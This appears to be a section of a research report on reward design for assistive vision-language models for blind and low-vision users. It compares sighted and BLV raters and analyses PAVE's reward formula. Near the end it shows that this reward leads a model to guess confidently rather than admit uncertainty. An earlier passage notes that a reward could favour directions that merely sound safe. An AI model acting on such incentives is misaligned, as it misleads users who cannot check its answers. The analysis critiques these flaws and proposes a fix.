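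Criteria from users still improve on ordinary proxy rating. A sighted annotator who has to count wrong distances will catch errors that one giving a general impression would miss. The method works best for criteria that can be checked against the photograph, and less well for sufficiency, because how much information is enough depends on the person walking. Kim and colleagues suggest that later scorers should account for whether someone uses a cane or a guide dog, which is a form of personalised preference learning.

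### Safety, recruitment and cost

Safety is the best reason for using sighted raters. The BLV participants in VL-GuideData most often gave directions an overall score of 4 out of 5, while the sighted annotators, who could compare directions with the photograph, thought many needed significant improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups rated different sets of directions, but the difference is consistent with other evidence that BLV people can't detect some visual errors. A reward based only on BLV ratings could favour directions that sound safe but lead users into traffic.

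That argument covers direction, distance and invented objects, but it doesn't justify letting sighted people or a model judge decide whether an answer is useful to a BLV person. In both of Sightation's direct comparisons, the sighted educators' estimates of usefulness contradicted the BLV educators' ratings.

Recruiting BLV participants is difficult. Kang and colleagues ran out of BLV educators and had to use sighted people for one comparison. But evaluating a finished model takes far fewer people than labelling 16,000 pairs. VL-GuideData paid BLV participants about $34 for a session of up to 90 minutes, so even a few dozen sessions would cost little. Cost can explain why a model judge gave thousands of training rewards, but not why nobody asked even a few BLV people to listen to PAVE's answers.

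### Would this work for a text assistant?

Collecting preferences from blind and low-vision (BLV) people should in some ways be easier for text than for images. A blind person can't compare directions with a photograph, but can compare an answer about phone plans with the company's price list. The safety argument for using sighted raters is therefore much weaker for text, and BLV people could choose between answers themselves, in the app they normally use.

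PAVE's reward could also rank the phone-plan answers. Suppose answers A and B both name the cheapest plan, and screen-reader users give A a quality score of 2 and B a score of 5. The reward is then 2.4 for A and 3.0 for B, while an answer that names the wrong plan gets at most 1, however clear it is. The quality scores would have to come from people who listened to the answers, or from a judge tested against those people's scores.

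Comparable preference data don't seem to exist for slow readers or for people who can't check an answer. Slow readers could supply criteria as the blind and low-vision interviewees did, and one of those criteria might not need a judge, since a developer can time how long people take to find the price. People with dyslexia should also be easier to recruit, because they far outnumber blind people.

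People who can't check an answer would need a different reward formula. They can judge whether the answer tells them what to do, but someone else has to check whether it is right. PAVE's reward also encourages guessing. If the video doesn't show the answer, "I can't tell" can count as correct. But if the video does show it, an unsure model that says so presumably gets a C of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. With equal quality scores, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting uncertainty. The filter doesn't help, because it discards groups in which every answer is wrong, and the model might have learned from those groups that admitting uncertainty is better than making a confident mistake.

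A developer could fix this by giving an admission of doubt its own value between 0 and 2 in place of 2C. At a value of 1, guessing scores higher on average only if the model has a better than even chance of being right. The best value depends on how many mistakes the reader catches. If, as before, a correct answer about phone plans is worth 10 points and an undetected mistake loses 60, and the effort of checking is ignored, a reader who catches 90 per cent of mistakes benefits from an answer that is at least 37.5 per cent likely to be right, so the admission should earn 0.75. For a reader who catches 10 per cent, the answer needs to be about 84 per cent likely to be right, so the admission should earn about 1.7.
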